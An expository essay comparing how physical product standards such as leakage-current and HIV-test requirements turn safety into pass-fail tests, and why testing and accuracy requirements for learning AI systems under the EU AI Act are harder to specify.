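# Testing and safety requirements for AI systems, and why they differ from physical product standards

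## How a product standard turns safety into a test

A product standard is a published document that sets requirements for a type of product and explains how to check that they are met. Committees of engineers from manufacturers, test laboratories and public bodies write most standards, working under organisations such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical equipment. Kettles, lifts, toys and pacemakers all have standards, and much of their text concerns safety. Legislators now want to treat artificial intelligence the same way. The European Union wrote its AI Act as a product safety law, so the rules for a program that ranks job applicants are structured much like the rules for a toaster.

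Instruments cannot measure safety directly, so standards writers must replace the goal that a product should hurt nobody with a test that a laboratory can run and score as pass or fail. They do this with a test requirement, a clause that names a property, the conditions and procedure for testing it, and the result that counts as a pass. Each requirement needs a metric, the number computed from test results that represents the property. The metric must be valid, meaning that it has some bearing on the harm people fear. Somebody must also decide how far the test conditions may vary, how many items or trials the laboratory needs, and how closely a repeated test should agree with the first. The requirement also needs an acceptance limit, the value that the result must reach or must not exceed, and an authority that cares whether the product passed.

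### The leakage current of a household appliance

Because no insulation is perfect, a little current escapes from the live parts of a running kettle or drill to the casing, and it can pass through anyone touching the casing to the ground. Engineers call this leakage current, and enough of it gives a shock. The IEC's general safety standard for household appliances, IEC 60335-1, has a clause on leakage current. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2024) reproduces the 2020 edition of the IEC standard without changes.

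The standard's requirements start out vague. Appliances must function safely in normal use and cause no danger to people or surroundings, even when users are careless. Leakage current at operating temperature "shall not be excessive", and engineers could reasonably disagree about what counts as excessive. But each of these requirements is followed by a sentence that makes compliance depend on specified tests, which leave little room for disagreement.

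The laboratory sets up one appliance, as the manufacturer supplies it, in a draught-free room at 20 °C, give or take 5 °C. The technician puts it in the most unfavourable position that can occur in normal use and turns any controls the user can alter to their most unfavourable setting. The technician also disconnects the radio interference filters, because they would pass some current of their own, and then runs the appliance above its rating. Motor-operated appliances run at 1.06 times their rated voltage, which is about 244 volts for one rated at 230. Heating appliances run at 1.15 times their rated power, so a 2,000-watt heater draws 2,300 watts. The appliance runs for as long as the worst conditions of normal use would last.

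The technician then measures the current. On an appliance with an earthed metal casing (class I), the technician measures between each pole of the supply and the casing, and a plain low-impedance ammeter is enough. An appliance that relies on double or reinforced insulation (class II) may have no metal to clip a lead onto, so the technician lays metal foil no larger than 20 by 10 centimetres, roughly the size of a hand, against the surface and moves it until it has covered every part. Another IEC standard specifies the measuring circuit for this case, which simulates how a human body responds to current.

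A portable class I appliance passes if its leakage current is no higher than 0.75 milliamperes. The limit is 0.35 milliamperes at the peak of the cycle for class II appliances and 3.5 milliamperes for stationary class I appliances with a motor. Stationary class I heaters may leak 0.75 milliamperes per kilowatt of rated power, up to 5 milliamperes, so a 3-kilowatt heater may leak 2.25. The limits presumably differ because people hold portable appliances, while stationary ones stay where they were installed. These figures come from the international text, and iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 60335-1:2023/A11:2023* (2023) lists modifications to the leakage-current clause for the European version.

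### Why two laboratories reach the same verdict

A second laboratory that repeats the test will not get exactly the same number, because its mains supply, room and meters differ slightly from those of the first. The IEC's *Application of Uncertainty of Measurement to Conformity Assessment Activities* (2004), a guide for laboratories that test electrical products, describes two ways to handle this variation.

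The laborious way to decide whether a product passes is to calculate the uncertainty of the reading. The laboratory lists everything that could have shifted the reading, from the calibration of the meter to the rounding of constants, expresses each contribution as a standard deviation and combines them. The product passes if there is at least a 50 percent probability that the true value is within the limit.

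Most routine testing avoids this calculation. Under what laboratories call the accuracy method, the technician keeps every important source of variation within a prescribed band, then compares the reading directly with the acceptance limit. The guide's sample bands include ±2 percent for supply voltage, ±0.5 percent for its frequency and ±2 °C for room temperature. The method also requires trained staff and documented procedures. The worked example is a power supply rated at 5 volts, whose output must stay within 5 percent of that rating. The technician connects it to the mains, loads it to its rated current, reads 5.1 volts and passes it. Even a 1.5 percent error in that reading would be less than 0.08 volts, too small to take the output over the 5.25-volt limit.

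Laboratories still work this way. UL (2025), a large testing company, allows meters an error of 1.5 percent of full scale for up to 1,000 volts at ordinary mains frequencies, and 5 percent above 20 kilohertz. The IEC's *Application of measurement uncertainty to conformity assessment activities in the electrotechnical sector* (2023) is the present guide on the subject.

The method also assumes that variation between samples of a product is negligible, so the laboratory tests only one unless the standard specifies more. This is reasonable for products made on one production line from one set of drawings. Small differences in results also matter less because experts set the limits by consensus, and exceeding one slightly creates no imminent hazard. If two laboratories disagree about whether an appliance with a leakage current of almost exactly 0.75 milliamperes passes, their disagreement does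 little harm.

By 2004, more than 40 countries and about 60 certification bodies had agreed to accept test reports under a common scheme, according to the IEC, so a manufacturer could test a product once and sell it widely. Agreement between laboratories does not make a product safe, however, and the Bureau of Indian Standards warns in its foreword that compliance does not completely guarantee safety or performance.

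### A property that is only a percentage

Leakage current is a convenient example because it has a unit, but many important properties don't. The rate at which a diagnostic test misses infections is a proportion, which can only be estimated by trying the test on many specimens. EU regulators have still written tight requirements for it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) covers certain diagnostic tests in class D, the class with the highest risk, among them tests for HIV, hepatitis B and C and SARS-CoV-2. Two metrics carry most of the weight. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive specimens that the test detects, and specificity is the share of truly negative ones that it correctly clears. For first-line HIV antibody tests, the kind a clinic or blood bank uses before any confirmation, the main figures are these:

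| Specimens | Laboratory test | Rapid test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-1 positive | at least 400 | at least 400 | all detected |
| HIV-2 positive | at least 100 | at least 100 | all detected |
| Unselected blood donors | at least 5,000 | at least 1,000 | specificity of at least 99.5% (laboratory) or 99% (rapid) |
| Hospital patients | at least 200 | at least 200 | manufacturer identifies any limitations |

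A laboratory test may give at most 25 false positives among 5,000 donors, and a rapid test at most 10 among 1,000. Either test fails if it misses even one of the 500 positives.

Much of the regulation is meant to stop manufacturers from meeting these counts with easy specimens. The HIV-1 positives must include 40 that do not belong to subtype B, and at least three of every available subtype. For laboratory tests, 25 of the positives must be serum no more than a day old. Donor specimens must come from consecutive donations at at least two donation centres, without excluding first-time donors. Manufacturers must also test specimens that are likely to give a wrong result, such as those from pregnant women or people who have recently had a vaccination. The whole evaluation must use a population equivalent to the European one. These rules fix the conditions for measuring a percentage, much as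 the 20 °C room and the 1.06 times rated voltage do for measuring a current.

The manufacturer also has to establish the right answer for every specimen, using other up-to-date devices already on the European market. Where results conflict, the manufacturer must resolve the conflict as far as possible by running further devices, using another method, reviewing the patient's clinical status or testing later specimens from the same patient. A false positive counts against the test only if it occurs repeatedly.

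Manufacturers of home HIV tests must also check whether an untrained person gets the same result as a professional. At least 100 lay people must read and interpret a range of results, including weak positives and invalid ones. The manufacturer then needs at least 200 lay people who know they are positive, 400 who do not know their status and 200 at high risk of infection. Unlike the leakage-current test, this part of the evaluation covers the instructions and the user as well as the product.

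In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the regulatory consultant Ranj Zuhdi use this specification as their model of a requirement that anyone can verify objectively. They remark that "very little ambiguity is left" in it. That is a fair description of the requirements for antibody tests, except in the first weeks of infection, when antibodies are only beginning to appear. For that period, the regulation sets the number of specimens at 40 or more but requires only that sensitivity "shall represent the state of the art". For tests that detect the virus's genetic material, most rows of the table prescribe how many specimens to run but have this phrase instead of a numerical limit, so the pass mark depends on what the best devices can do. One row that does have a number requires the test to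 find at least 99 percent of 100 or more weakly positive specimens.

Requirements this precise are also hard to meet. According to MedTech Dive, the industry association MedTech Europe objected that some of the required samples are very hard to source, but the Commission kept the disputed parts.

### How EU law makes a test binding

A test is binding only if a law makes it so. The top layer of EU product law is deliberately general. The legislator writes essential requirements, which state the safety result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to others. For diagnostic tests, these requirements are in an annex to a 2017 regulation. The annex covers performance characteristics such as sensitivity and specificity in general terms and does not include the figure of 5,000 donors.

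The detail normally comes from harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that spells out an essential requirement in detail, and they work closely with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the product meets the essential requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow it has to show from first principles that the product is safe enough. Few companies want to do this, because it is easier to show a regulator a reading of 0.4 milliamperes than to argue about what "excessive" means.

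The HIV specification is a common specification, which the European Commission can write itself where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or where there are public health concerns. The Commission's *Common specifications* page explains that manufacturers of diagnostic devices must follow these specifications or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well. This is a firmer obligation than a harmonised standard creates, and a public authority sets the numbers rather than a committee in which industry has a lot of influence.

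Before a product goes on sale, someone has to check it against the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For an ordinary household appliance, the manufacturer does this alone, keeps the test reports on file and puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it complies. For riskier products, such as HIV tests, an outside assessor has to take part. These assessors are called notified bodies because national governments designate them and notify the Commission of the choice. Once products are on the market, regulators in each member state, called market surveillance authorities, check them and can act against those that fail.

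A precise test requirement makes each of these jobs easier. The manufacturer knows beforehand what will pass, the notified body can repeat the measurement, and an authority that finds a bad product can cite a number. If the requirement is vague, they each have to judge for themselves, and they may disagree.

The AI Act takes the same approach. Its heaviest product requirements fall on high-risk AI systems, those for use in sensitive settings such as medical devices or education. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, must run a risk management system, govern the training data, keep documentation, arrange for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. These requirements are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which goes beyond the physical injuries that product law has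 mostly dealt with. The essential requirements are deliberately open-ended. Pouget and Zuhdi quote two of them: people must be able to oversee the system effectively, and data must have "appropriate statistical properties". These are no vaguer than a rule that an appliance's leakage current must not be excessive, but appliance standards give the limit in milliamperes, while the standards meant to provide such detail for AI were incomplete and immature when Pouget and Zuhdi examined them. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform many tasks and have no single intended purpose.

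### What a learning system is

An electric kettle cuts the power when the water reaches a certain temperature because an engineer wrote that rule into its controller. A learning system is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Suppose a company wants software that finds tumours in chest X-rays. Its engineers collect many thousands of images on which radiologists have already marked the tumours. They set up a program with a great many adjustable internal numbers, show it an image, and compare its answer with the radiologist's. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to bring the answer slightly closer to the radiologist's. After a vast number of repetitions, most of the answers are right. The system's behaviour now depends on those numbers, and no engineer chose any of them individually.

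An inspector can read the kettle's rule and judge whether it is sensible, but the X-ray system has no comparable rule to read. Pouget and Zuhdi compare most machine learning systems to the human body rather than to an engine designed part by part, and conclude that assessing their behaviour requires intensive testing. Even so, 240 AI-based medical devices obtained the CE marking in Europe between 2015 and March 2020, over half of them for radiology. No standard dealt with AI in such devices, but most did one narrow job and had learned from a well-defined, closed set of data, so regulators felt they understood the devices well enough to judge them.

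Pouget and Zuhdi wrote in March 2024 that requirements in AI standards "remain more subjective than those in other fields", where laboratories measure physical properties such as voltage and current. Some standards organisations had suggested that the EU should not use its product safety framework for AI at all if the requirements involved subjective testing and the law still required a high level of legal certainty.

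The lack of units such as volts or amperes is probably not the only reason AI standards differ from physical product standards. A missed infection has no unit either, yet regulators wrote an HIV specification that states how many specimens to test and how many errors to allow. They had some advantages. Other methods can establish whether a specimen contains the virus, and enough specimens exist, though they are not always easy to obtain. The product also has only one job, and hardly anyone disputes that missing a known positive is a failure. The question for learning systems is how many of these advantages standards writers can count on, and what they can still require where one is missing.

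## Why ordinary software was already hard to test, and what learning adds

Standards writers had trouble with software long before programs learned from data, because software does not wear out. The contacts in a relay corrode, and after enough years one of them sticks. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but a manufacturer that has tested thousands can estimate how many will fail per million hours. Engineers call this random failure. But if a program gives a wrong result, somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it, and it will give the same wrong result whenever it gets the same input. This is a systematic failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety equipment, defines it as a failure with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can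 remove. Hardware can fail this way too, if the drawings are wrong.

The leakage-current test works on a single appliance because samples vary little. Copies of a program are identical, so testing one copy tests them all. But every copy also has the same mistakes, and a test reveals a mistake only if it includes an input that triggers it. A laboratory could try all 1,024 combinations of ten on/off inputs in an afternoon, but 64 such inputs have about 18 quintillion combinations. Although a second relay protects against the first one sticking, a second copy of a faulty program helps little because it fails at the same moment as the first.

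### How IEC 61508 deals with software

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that carry out a safety function, such as stopping a press when someone reaches into it. It is the basis of standards for machinery, trains and process plants, and the car industry has adapted it as ISO 26262. Engineers first list the dangerous situations and assess the risk in each, then use that assessment to choose one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

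Each level has a target failure rate one-tenth that of the level below. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the target is the probability that it fails dangerously when called on. For equipment that works continuously, the target is the number of dangerous failures per hour. The scale stops at one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of the part on software.

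Engineers can check the hardware against such a target by calculation. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that the standard requires a quantitative assessment of random faults, with a maximum permissible probability of failure, but prescribes methods for dealing with systematic errors. For software, the standard lists these methods in long tables, with one or more for each stage from the specification to later modifications. Each row gives a technique and its rating for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

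The 2025 draft acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet under this arrangement a manufacturer that has met all the requirements may claim to have reached the target failure rate. Much of the evidence for a billion-hour claim is therefore a record of how people made and checked the code.

### What the record assumes

Such a record is useful only if somebody has written down what the program should do, because otherwise a tester cannot tell a right result from a wrong one. The program must also be divisible into simple components, so that engineers can check each one in isolation and then validate them in combination, as Pouget and Zuhdi describe.

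An assessor must also be able to trace each requirement to its code and test. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) works through an example for a service that diagnoses medical images. The user requires the service to give no diagnosis when an image's quality is outside the operating domain, the range of conditions for which the provider declares the system fit. Engineers turn this into a narrower requirement on one module, a gate that must reject every blurred image. A programmer then writes a test that feeds blurred images to the gate and fails if any gets through, and labels the test with the requirement's number so that anyone who sees it fail can look up the requirement.

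Structural coverage is a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. The version that programmers quote most is branch coverage, the share of the possible routes out of each decision that at least one test has taken. Suppose the controller of a kettle has two rules:

1. If the water has reached 100 °C, switch the power off. If not, do nothing.
2. If the lid is open, switch the power off. If not, switch it on.

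Two decisions with two outcomes each make four branches. A tester first tries water at 60 °C with the lid closed. The program takes the "if not" branch at both decisions and correctly switches the power on. This test covers two of the four branches, or 50 percent. The tester then tries water at 100 °C with the lid open. The program takes the other two branches and correctly switches the power off. Coverage is now 100 percent, and both tests have passed. But when the water boils with the lid closed, the first rule switches the power off and the second switches it straight back on, so the kettle boils dry.

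Full coverage shows that every branch has been tried, not that the program is correct. Testers can use a low figure to decide where to look next, but the other techniques have to catch the errors that coverage misses. A colleague who read the two rules would probably notice that they clash, and a tester whose specification required the power to be off whenever the water boils would test that with the lid closed.

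IEC 61508's tables list 100 percent coverage of entry points, statements, branches and, most strictly, the separate conditions inside each decision. The two kettle tests would satisfy all four, because each decision has only one condition. Branch coverage is still everyday practice. For example, the 576 tests that Arief and colleagues use to develop their own software must run at least 95 percent of its branches.

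### What is left of this for a neural network

Most learning systems today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes on the sum. In many networks, a unit passes on the sum only if it is positive.

Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels in a chest X-ray amount to a tumour, which is why a company would train a system to find them. The company can still specify the task, the image format and an acceptable error rate, but the detailed instructions that ordinary software would need are in the training images and the radiologists' markings. The ISO/IEC report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has reissued unchanged, describes the choice of training data, together with the formula that scores errors during training, as a replacement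 for the specification. If the system misses a tumour behind a rib, the company cannot trace the error to a written instruction that a programmer failed to carry out. The training set may have had too few such images, a radiologist may have marked some of them wrongly, or the system may have failed to learn a pattern that was in the data.

Tracing software's behaviour back to its requirements also becomes harder when part of the software is learned. In Arief and colleagues' example, a neural network gives each image a blur score, and a gate rejects images that score above 0.35. That threshold is an ordinary rule that an assessor can trace to the user's requirement. But whether an image scores 0.34 or 0.36 depends on the network's weights, and no requirement refers to any of them.

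The units of a network have no separate stated function either. An engineer can test a kettle's temperature routine on its own because somebody decided what it was for, whereas training adjusts every weight to improve the final answer. This makes a network harder to repair as well as to inspect. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the safeguards so that they do not interfere with each other, and check each one separately. If the X-ray company adds images of tumours behind ribs and retrains its system, the change can also affect the results for images that the system used to get right. The ISO/IEC report warns that data added to reduce one risk can interfere with the measures against others, so the company would be unwise to repeat only the tests for tumours behind ribs.

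Branch coverage becomes almost useless for neural networks. The program that runs a network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so images of a healthy chest and a diseased one take much the same route through the code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), an early paper on testing neural networks, ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100 percent of the code of every network in the experiment.

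### Coverage measures made for neural networks

*DeepXplore* proposed counting units instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates, meaning it pushes their output above a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of statement coverage. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most 34 percent of the units, so neuron coverage at least left room for improvement. The DeepXplore program searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same job disagree, while trying to activate as many units as possible. If two networks disagree about whether a road bends left or right, at least one of them is wrong, so the program can find errors without anyone labeling the pictures.

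Most of the evidence suggests that higher neuron coverage does not go with finding more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) scored many subsets of test inputs on seven coverage measures, including plain neuron coverage, and compared the scores with the number of faults each subset revealed. It concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection".

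Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated earlier experiments comparing coverage-driven testing with gradient-based testing, which uses the network's own weights to calculate how to alter an input so that the network gives a wrong answer. Coverage-driven testing was again less effective. However, retraining the network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so coverage-driven testing may still find problems that gradient-based methods leave in place.

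Some results are more favourable. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced a measure based on the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, and reported that it correlated strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviewed that paper and reported new experiments. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), inputs that activated more of the units on a "critical pathway" failed more often. But the method had already singled out those units as critical. That helps locate a fault, but a tester learns little from this about the value of activating all the other units.

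Even a reliable correlation would not give standards writers an acceptance limit. With ordinary code, 100 percent branch coverage means that every branch somebody wrote has run at least once. Nobody assigns a unit in a network a particular job, so activating it does not test a specific function. *DeepXplore* reports that a complete test set of malicious and harmless files already reached 100 percent neuron coverage. A laboratory would learn nothing more from the measure after that, however many mistakes the network still made.

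The other substitute is to assess the test data without examining the inside of the network. The ISO/IEC report gives four criteria for this, starting from the hazard analysis. Every dangerous scenario needs matching data, the data must include all reasonable variations of that scenario, the data must be plentiful and diverse enough, and results should stay stable when an input changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

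A camera that stops a robot when a person comes near might have to work across variations in posture, clothing, lighting, distance and background. With four values for each, there are 1,024 combinations. A team that cannot photograph them all can use combinatorial testing, a technique from ordinary software, to cover every pair of values with as few as 16 pictures. An inspector can then check what share of the pairs the pictures cover.

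This seems more promising than counting units, because people can understand and fill each gap in the data. But it depends entirely on the list of variations. If nobody thought to list a worker carrying a large sheet of glass, data coverage can be complete without one. The report also gives no figures on how many faults its criteria find, so the case for them rests on engineering judgement.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

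The current edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) lists AI in its table of techniques for software architecture. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the entry is "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, because AI may make it harder to achieve correctness, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a verifiable, testable design. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the entry is neutral at SIL 1. Pouget and Zuhdi also read the standard as advising against AI in safety-critical systems.

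The row's full title, however, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the underlying clause, which is about AI that helps to forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance and supervision. That describes a program that helps a control system cope with its own faults, not a camera that has learned to recognise people. *AI at work* concludes that the standard does not cover learning systems.

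The narrow reading fits the text better, but it barely helps a manufacturer, because a learned person detector would still have to satisfy all the other tables, which assume a specification and readable code. Other industries have similar obstacles. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists nuclear power and aviation among the fields whose standards ban AI at high integrity levels. It finds that only the car standard, ISO 26262, allows AI, because that standard does not mention it.

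A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 3 (software requirements) closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition will probably not include a test for neural networks, because the AI requirements in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 only refer to outside guidance. That suggests IEC has removed the fault-correction row, although its summaries of the changes do not mention this.

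The draft scope of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI released for comment, is clearer about which software the standard covers. The standard applies as it stands to class I, AI that engineers can assess with existing methods. It applies to class II, which includes models learned from data, only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion specification on which ISO/IEC was still collecting comments in April 2026. The draft scope of Part 3 mentions all three classes, including class III, the hardest to assess, but the sentence is too compressed to make clear what applies to each class.

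### Whether the difference is only one of degree

An engineer who has certified software for years could fairly argue that neural networks are a harder case of an old problem, because the traditional evidence never proved that software was safe. IEC itself says that the requirements against systematic faults rest on industry experience and judgement. A manufacturer may claim one failure in a billion hours for a program that nobody has run for nearly that long, and a kettle can boil dry even when tests have covered every branch of its code. Many ordinary programs are also too large for any one person to understand, and many specifications are vague.

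The ISO/IEC report supports the objection up to a point. An annex goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row and judges whether each technique still works for AI. Many do:

| Technique | Use for AI |
|---|---|
| Black-box testing (checking outputs without looking inside) | applicable |
| Probabilistic testing | applicable, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
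| Tracing requirements to tests | applicable |
| 100% branch coverage | applicable to the code, but less informative than usual |
| Coding standards | applicable to supporting libraries, very difficult for the model itself |
| Formal proof | possible for portions, hardly for the whole application |

The techniques that work best for machine learning test software without examining its internals. Those that depend on reading the software mostly work only for the code around the model. IEC 61508 relies on both kinds, so learning does more than make its techniques harder to apply. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the standard's techniques do not handle software whose internal structure nobody can analyse, and that the obvious alternative, statistical evaluation, is controversial for safety-related software. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases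 as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that choosing safety measures by safety integrity level (SIL) can hardly work for machine learning.

A developer may claim a failure rate without measuring it partly because industry has used the techniques in the tables for decades, on programs that people specified, wrote and read, and has some idea of how well they work. A committee could draw up a similar table for training neural networks, with balanced data and independent labelling "highly recommended" at SIL 3, but it would have far less experience to judge whether training a network that way justifies claiming a SIL 3 failure rate. Until it has that experience, a provider has to rely more on tests of the finished system than the maker of an ordinary controller would.

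## Choosing a property that can be measured

If a provider has to rely on tests of the finished system, someone must first decide what those tests should measure. The requirements for leakage current and for HIV tests both specify a quantity, the population of cases, a procedure that another laboratory can repeat, and a pass rule. Both are also supported by evidence linking the quantity to harm.

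A property that lacks any of these is hard to turn into a test requirement. If nobody states the population, a manufacturer can choose easy test cases. If nobody has shown that the property is linked to harm, a product can pass and still hurt people. AI researchers already measure many things, so a quantity is often easy to find for learning systems.

### How a useless program can be 99.8 percent accurate

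The AI Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, whose makers claimed 99.8 percent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no" could score about as well.

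Suppose that two programs screen 100,000 people, 200 of whom have melanoma. One program always answers "no". The other has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, so it detects nine in ten people with melanoma and clears nine in ten people without it.

| | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,980 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90% |
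| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | none raised | 1.8% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 50% | 90% |

The useless program scores higher on accuracy because almost everyone is healthy. The detector scores higher on balanced accuracy, which gives the 200 people with melanoma as much weight as the 99,800 healthy people. But a clinic would have to examine all 10,160 people the detector flags, and only about one in 56 of them has melanoma.

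Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a headline about the app that reports 99.8 percent accuracy "in ruling out cancer". That may mean the share of "no" answers that are right, which is a different metric. The program that always answers "no" would score 99.8 percent on that too.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission's request for standards under the EU AI Act defines accuracy as the ability to do the intended task, not in the statistical sense, so a provider may pick other metrics. The provider must list them in the technical documentation and justify them, but neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a metric for a particular use.

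### Four choices behind a score

According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, whether a model counts as accurate enough depends on four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the limit. They argue that each choice involves a value judgement as well as a technical decision.

The judgement is easiest to see in the choice of metric. Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as one error each, although the first can kill and the second usually means an anxious wait and an unnecessary examination. A developer could give missed cases more weight. In the example, the detector prevents 180 misses but raises 9,980 false alarms, or about 55 for each miss prevented. Anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 55 false alarms should prefer the detector to the program that always answers "no". Some ethicists would reject the calculation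 altogether, because it assumes that a death can be weighed against a clinic's time.

Developers who use several metrics must decide how to balance them. A popular solution is the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity in a single number (their harmonic mean). The detector's F1 score is only 3.5 percent because its precision is so low. A detector with the two figures swapped, 90 percent precision and 1.8 percent sensitivity, would have the same F1 score but would find only three or four of the 200 melanomas. Some versions of the score give one of the two more weight, but the weight has a non-linear effect, so it is hard for an outsider to work out what the developer prioritised. Reporting the metrics separately is more transparent, but the developer must still decide how to balance them when setting a limit for each.

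Measurement involves judgment as well as technique. The test images should resemble the patients who will use the system, but melanoma looks different in different populations, and no test set can represent every group well. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and six age bands make 60 combinations, so 200 melanomas would provide about three for each. The developer has to choose which groups to measure properly, and a system could do badly for older black women without anyone noticing. Several images may also come from the same patient, in which case it is usually better to keep them together when dividing the data between training and testing, because the provider wants to know how the system performs on new patients.

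The last choice is the acceptance limit. A hospital that replaces dermatologists' check-ups with the system might require it to outperform the dermatologists. If general practitioners only use it as an extra check, a lower score may be enough. Human performance seems a natural standard, but the hospital still has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work for the Act's accuracy requirement, because it covers so many different uses. Their argument is persuasive for the Act as a whole but less so for a single use. The HIV specification involves the same kinds of judgement, since it allows a few false alarms but no missed positives. The people who wrote it could still set a precise requirement, because they had the authority to make that judgement and the product had only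 one job. Who has that authority for AI is a separate problem.

### Whether a metric measures what it should

A metric is valid if it reflects the property or harm it is supposed to represent. Psychologists have worried about validity for decades because they cannot measure things like personality directly. The same difficulty affects benchmarks, the sets of tasks that researchers use to compare language models. A benchmark called a reasoning test may instead measure whether a model has memorised the answers.

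To assess a test's validity, researchers can ask whether it covers all the important parts of a property, whether its tasks resemble real use, and whether its scores predict later performance. They can also check whether its scores agree more closely with scores from other tests of the same property than with scores from tests of something else. For the melanoma detector, researchers could check whether it still finds melanomas in photographs taken by patients at home, and whether clinics that use it find more cancers early.

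In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language-model benchmarks handle these questions. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those against the selection criteria, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 articles and answered questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

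Most articles (78.2 percent) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. One example is "harmlessness", which is a problem for anyone writing a safety standard. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4 percent presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

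GSM8K is one of the better benchmarks, but its validity has limits. It consists of school mathematics word problems, and a model gets a point if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also did significantly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because some of the original questions were in their training data.

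The review leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, and it includes no articles from after 2024. Judging validity is also partly subjective. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the results make it hard to recommend that a standards committee simply set a pass mark on a well-known benchmark. The committee would first need evidence that a higher score means less harm, and almost half of the articles give no argument for validity.

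### What tests can establish about different properties

Task performance is the property closest to the HIV model. If experts can establish the right answers and the provider has a representative sample of cases, a test shows how often the system is right on cases of that kind. The result is weak evidence of how the system would perform at a hospital with different scanners or patients, and it doesn't show which errors matter most. Robustness, meaning how well performance holds up when somebody disturbs the inputs, needs separate tests.

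The rate of harmful outputs depends heavily on who is using the system. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 ordinary prompts and to one in ten prompts from people trying to provoke one. If one prompt in 1,000 comes from the second group, about 2 answers in 10,000 will be harmful. If one in ten does, about 100 will be, even though the chatbot is the same. A laboratory can fairly compare two chatbots on a fixed set of prompts, but to estimate the rate in use, it also needs to know what prompts people send.

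Somebody must also decide which answers are harmful. Instructions for picking a lock may help a burglar or a person who has lost their keys. Human raters can follow a written definition, and the laboratory can measure how often they agree. High agreement shows that the definition is clear enough to apply consistently, but does not prove that the answers they mark as harmful lead to injuries or crimes.

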